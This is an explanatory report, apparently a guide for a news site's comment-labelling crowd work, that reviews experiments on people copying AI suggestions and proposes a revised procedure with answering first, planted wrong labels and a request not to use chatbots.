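The main drawback is the extra time workers need to judge every comment from scratch. The effect on speed depends on the task. Fort and Sagot's annotators were much slower without suggestions, but the workers who labelled the New York conversation quotes were faster.

The site can save time by showing the model's label only when it differs from the worker's. In the earlier example of a worker with 80% accuracy and a model with 90%, they disagreed on 26 comments in 100. Suppose a first answer takes 20 seconds and a second look takes 10. A second look at every comment would add 50% to the working time, but a second look at only the disagreements would add 13%.

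### Radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested two-stage answering on 19 veterinary radiologists. They all examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven of them saw an AI's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. The AI gave its confidence in each finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or higher. The researchers took the correct answers from the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined the images earlier.

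| | AI's output visible from the start | Own diagnosis first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

("Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

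The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off. The AI's confidence was almost the same just below and just above the cut-off, but only the findings above it had a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%, a smaller difference.

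The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. They may have become anchored to their own diagnoses instead. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that revising finished work takes effort, and these radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings. The news site's workers would have much less to reconsider after labelling one short comment, so they might switch more often.

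It is hard to tell whether the radiologists should have switched more often. The AI was 94% accurate, which is better than either group, but only about 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have been 93% accurate. However, 52% of the findings the AI flagged were present, compared with about 40% of those the radiologists reported.

Answering first didn't seem to take longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the fastest radiologist averaged about a minute and the slowest more than six, so with 19 people the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence that the groups followed the AI at different rates isn't strong either, because the researchers used one-sided tests and counted anything below *p* = 0.1 as significant.

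### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and push people to think. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

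With ordinary help, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With a forcing function, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary help | Forcing functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
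| Correct on all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions. The three did not differ significantly, and Buçinca and colleagues mostly report them together. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for making people think first, but not for two-stage answering in particular.

People did much better on the quarter of pictures that the AI got wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, so they must have lost accuracy on the others. The averages imply that they were right on roughly 72% of those with ordinary help and 67% with a forcing function. So part of the effect was that people became less willing to accept the AI's suggestions in general. But they followed wrong suggestions much less often and lost only about five points where the AI was right, which suggests that they also became somewhat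 better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

People also found the forcing functions more complex to use, and they tended to catch the fewest errors with the designs they trusted and liked most. As in the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals, people's preferences were a poor guide to what reduces copying.

The benefits also differed between people. Among those who said they enjoy thinking hard, the share of wrong suggestions followed fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

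### Is the revised answer still copied?

Asking workers to answer before they see the model's prediction protects the first label, but the revised label can depend on the model just as much as one from a worker who saw the prediction at the start. In Bo and colleagues' control group, everyone answered the logic questions alone first and still followed 56% of the wrong advice. A worker who first answers "toxic", then sees "not toxic" and switches may have noticed something new in the comment or may simply have given in, and the two answers don't show which.

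Revised labels can also hide differences between models. For example, one model might be right on 90% of comments, another on 70%, and the workers on 80%, with unrelated errors. The better model would then match the workers' first answers 74% of the time and the worse one 62%. If workers switch to the model's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, these figures rise to 87% and 81%, and the gap between the models shrinks from 12 points to 6.

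Some projects have someone other than the original annotator revise the labels. For *WhoSaidIt*, the language-learning company Duolingo had a trained annotator for each of 11 languages label short texts for attributes of the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. These annotators couldn't see any model's output. A senior expert then checked random samples, along with selected texts on which an LLM and the annotator disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

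This rule favours the person who worked independently, which helps prevent copying. Looking at disagreements is also a good way to find what people have overlooked. When the researchers compared labels from an earlier round of routine annotation with the new ones, the earlier positive labels were usually right, but annotators had often missed about half of the texts that should have had one.

Even so, each label was a yes or a no, so whenever the expert overturned an annotator in one of these disagreements, the new label matched the LLM's. Only the random checks could include texts on which the annotator and the LLM had made the same mistake. Similarly, if a news site shows workers the prediction only when it differs from their answer, every revision moves towards the model. The researchers didn't measure how much the LLM's output influenced the expert.

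The site should therefore keep the two answers in separate columns and test its model only against the first. If it can afford a second person to review the disagreements, that person could see both labels without knowing which came from the AI.

The task could also leave out the model's prediction and break the question into smaller ones, such as "Does the comment mock someone?" In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions on items where the model was unsure adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers showed no such sign of over-reliance.

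### The cost of disagreeing

Under line 5 of the news site's instructions, workers write a sentence whenever they change the model's label. Beck and colleagues tested a similar burden on the 2,784 people in their emissions experiment. Each participant checked ten suggested figures against tables and answered the same question as in the original line 4, "according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers, not an AI, had written the suggestions, using the kinds of mistakes LLMs had made on similar tables.

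They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or could simply move on.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants read that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

The researchers, who had registered their hypotheses in advance, scored everyone on the other seven tables.

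Participants who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. In a simple comparison, they were slightly more accurate than the others, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the other conditions, the participants' characteristics and the time they spent, but the reduction in corrections remained.

We would expect this if the extra work mainly made people more willing to accept the figures, without changing how well they could tell right ones from wrong ones. For a news site whose model is usually right, this might even improve overall accuracy. But it would also leave more of the model's errors in place, and workers check the labels to find those errors.

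Beck and colleagues propose having one group only judge whether suggestions are right and another group correct the rejected ones. This makes sense for emissions figures, where a correction means finding a number in a table. When there are only two labels, rejecting "not toxic" means choosing "toxic", so the only extra work is writing the sentence.

Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. That might prevent careless disagreement, but the emissions experiment suggests it would also discourage people from disagreeing when they are right.

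The site can collect explanations without making disagreement more work than agreement by asking for a sentence on a random tenth of the comments, whichever label the worker chose. If workers currently change about a tenth of the labels, they would write about as many sentences as now, and the site would also learn why they agree with the model.

#### Which errors people caught

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on what kind it was.

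| Error in the suggested figure | Participants who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| A slip such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants only had to compare the suggestion with the table to catch the first two kinds, but they had to understand the rules on the screen to catch the last. A missed insult in a sarcastic comment is more like the last kind, because the worker has to apply the site's definition to the comment.

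Participants who missed errors don't seem to have been rushing. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, and about as long on tables they got wrong as on tables they got right. But without a control group, the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors were copied. For the rule-breaking figures, explaining the rules more clearly might help more than any change to the procedure.

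#### Workers who are sceptical of AI

A week before the task, the researchers sent out a survey that included six questions about attitudes to AI and automation, and 1,230 of the people who answered it went on to check the tables. The more sceptical ones rejected more suggestions and were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and their results resembled those of the people who liked AI, so ordinary crowd workers may be closer to that group than to the sceptics.

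Hiring only sceptics on this evidence would be a mistake for the news site. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so people who rejected a lot of them had an advantage. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which does more harm when the model is usually right. The study couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The researchers recommend a large and varied group of workers.

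Knowing the subject may also help labellers resist a model's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's label and some without. When the AI's label was wrong and came with no explanation, crowd workers were wrong about 76% of the time and tutors about 66%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly, so the tutors may have done better because they were less likely to follow the wrong label.

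### Pay

The bonus in the emissions experiment made no clear difference to accuracy or any other measure. It was worth £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and only one participant in ten could win it. That averages 7.5 pence per participant, or about 4% of the basic pay. Many participants may not have thought it worth trying for. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best, in which case a larger bonus wouldn't have helped them understand the rules better. The earlier research they review has mixed results on whether paying for performance improves labels.

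How the site pays for ordinary work could matter more than a bonus. If it pays a fixed price per comment and requires a written sentence only for disagreeing, a worker who spends 20 seconds on the label and another 20 on the sentence earns half as much per minute as one who agrees. Paying by the hour, or asking for the same amount of writing whether workers agree or disagree, avoids this. A site that pays per comment should also raise its price if it introduces two-stage answering, or workers will have a reason to rush the first answer.

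The site can also promise that pay doesn't depend on agreeing with the model. Unlike a bonus, which gives workers another reason to be careful, this promise removes a reason to copy. Workers will believe it only if the site doesn't reject work for differing from the model's labels. None of these experiments tested such a promise.

### Planted wrong predictions

To find workers who copy, the site can show a deliberately wrong label as the model's prediction on a comment whose right label it already knows. Ordinary check questions don't catch copying if the model labels them correctly, because a worker who copies the label passes.

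The planted errors should be easy to spot if the site wants to identify individual workers who copy. Suppose a careful worker misses 18% of easy errors, the rate for swapped digits in the emissions experiment, and that these misses are unrelated. The chance of missing three out of three is 0.18³, or about 0.6%, while a worker who copies everything will miss all three. With errors that careful workers miss 69% of the time, like the rule-breaking figures, the chance of missing even five out of five is about 16%, so the site would wrongly accuse about one careful worker in six. Hard errors are still useful for estimating how many real errors get through, but the site shouldn't use them to decide whose pay to withhold.

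In the emissions experiment, starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. This is some reassurance for requesters who worry that planted errors will make workers distrust the model and reject its right labels. Beck and colleagues propose spreading planted errors throughout a task, and possibly adapting the task to how well people detect them, but they haven't tested this.

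The site should tell workers in advance that some labels are wrong on purpose. Otherwise it misleads them about the model, and workers who find out may stop trusting the instructions. After the batch, the site has to remove the planted labels from its data.

### Delays and extra clicks

A delay gives workers time to form an opinion before the prediction appears. Buçinca and colleagues included a 30-second wait for this reason, but that would be expensive for short comments because it adds more than eight hours per 1,000. Workers can also spend the wait in another browser tab, while two-stage answering at least makes them choose a label.

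A less demanding option is to require an extra click before people see the model's answer. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects. Everyone could click a button to see an LLM's answer. In one group, people who had done better than the LLM on a subject in a short quiz then had to click again to confirm. The confirmation message asked whether they really wanted to see the answer, and stated how many questions out of ten they and the LLM could each be expected to get right.

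People in that group looked at the LLM's answers less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to click twice. Collins and colleagues suggest that people had generalised from the LLM's weaknesses in other subjects, or had become more confident in themselves. Either explanation suggests that the message, as well as the extra click, made people look less often, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

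So if the news site makes workers click twice to see the AI's label on sarcastic comments, they may start to ignore the label on other comments too, such as complaints about parking. The experiment also didn't record what people would have answered before they looked, so some of its participants' clicks may have been harmless checks of an answer they had already chosen.

### Workers who use their own language model

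Hiding the site's prediction doesn't guarantee an independent label, because workers can ask a chatbot. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) first asked 161 crowd workers to summarise scientific abstracts and gave no instructions about LLMs. Using a classifier trained to recognise LLM-written summaries, they estimated that about a third of the workers had used an LLM.

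They then gave the same task to 720 other workers and tested two ways to prevent LLM use. Some workers read a direct request not to use LLMs, some read an indirect one ("Please do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words"), and the rest read neither. The researchers also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

The direct request and both obstacles significantly reduced LLM use, but the indirect request didn't. With the direct request and the image together, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards wouldn't have found most of those who still used an LLM. Of 31 workers whom the researchers identified as LLM users from strong signs, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

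Workers who read the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries, perhaps because they were afraid to reuse its wording. This drawback seems less likely to matter for a worker who only chooses between two labels.

In other ways, labelling makes the problem harder, because a one-word label contains no style for a classifier to recognise and a short comment is easy to retype. But labelling a comment takes so little time that asking a chatbot may not be worth the trouble. Obstacles based on images are also much less useful now. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while Veselovsky and colleagues were writing their paper, and they expected their estimates to date quickly. Asking workers directly not to use a chatbot still takes little effort, and it is better to explain why, since some may otherwise think that a chatbot's help improves their work.

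### Rewriting the procedure

Line 1 can still describe the model, but it should say that workers will see the AI's label only after giving their own. A site that wants accurate final labels could then replace lines 4 and 5 with these:

> 4. Read the comment. Is it "toxic" or "not toxic" by the definition in line 3? Choose a label and save it. You can't change this answer later.
> 5. If the AI's label is different from yours, you will see it next. Read the comment again and choose your final label. You can keep your first answer or change it.
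> 6. We will sometimes ask you to explain your label in one sentence. We choose these comments at random, not by your answer.
> 7. We have made some of the AI labels wrong on purpose, to check that people read the comments. Your pay doesn't depend on agreeing with the AI.
> 8. Please don't use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. We already have an AI's opinion and need yours.

On the second screen, both options should start unselected, so that keeping an answer takes as many clicks as changing it. The planted errors fit this procedure well because they show whether a worker who correctly labelled a comment "toxic" will switch after seeing a planted "not toxic", which is the most important kind of copying for the site to detect.

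The new sheet is longer and changes several things at once. If the site can test only one change separately, it should probably test the order of answering, because that adds the most time to every comment. A site that wants only independent labels does not need that test, because it can leave out lines 1, 5 and 7 and never show the prediction.
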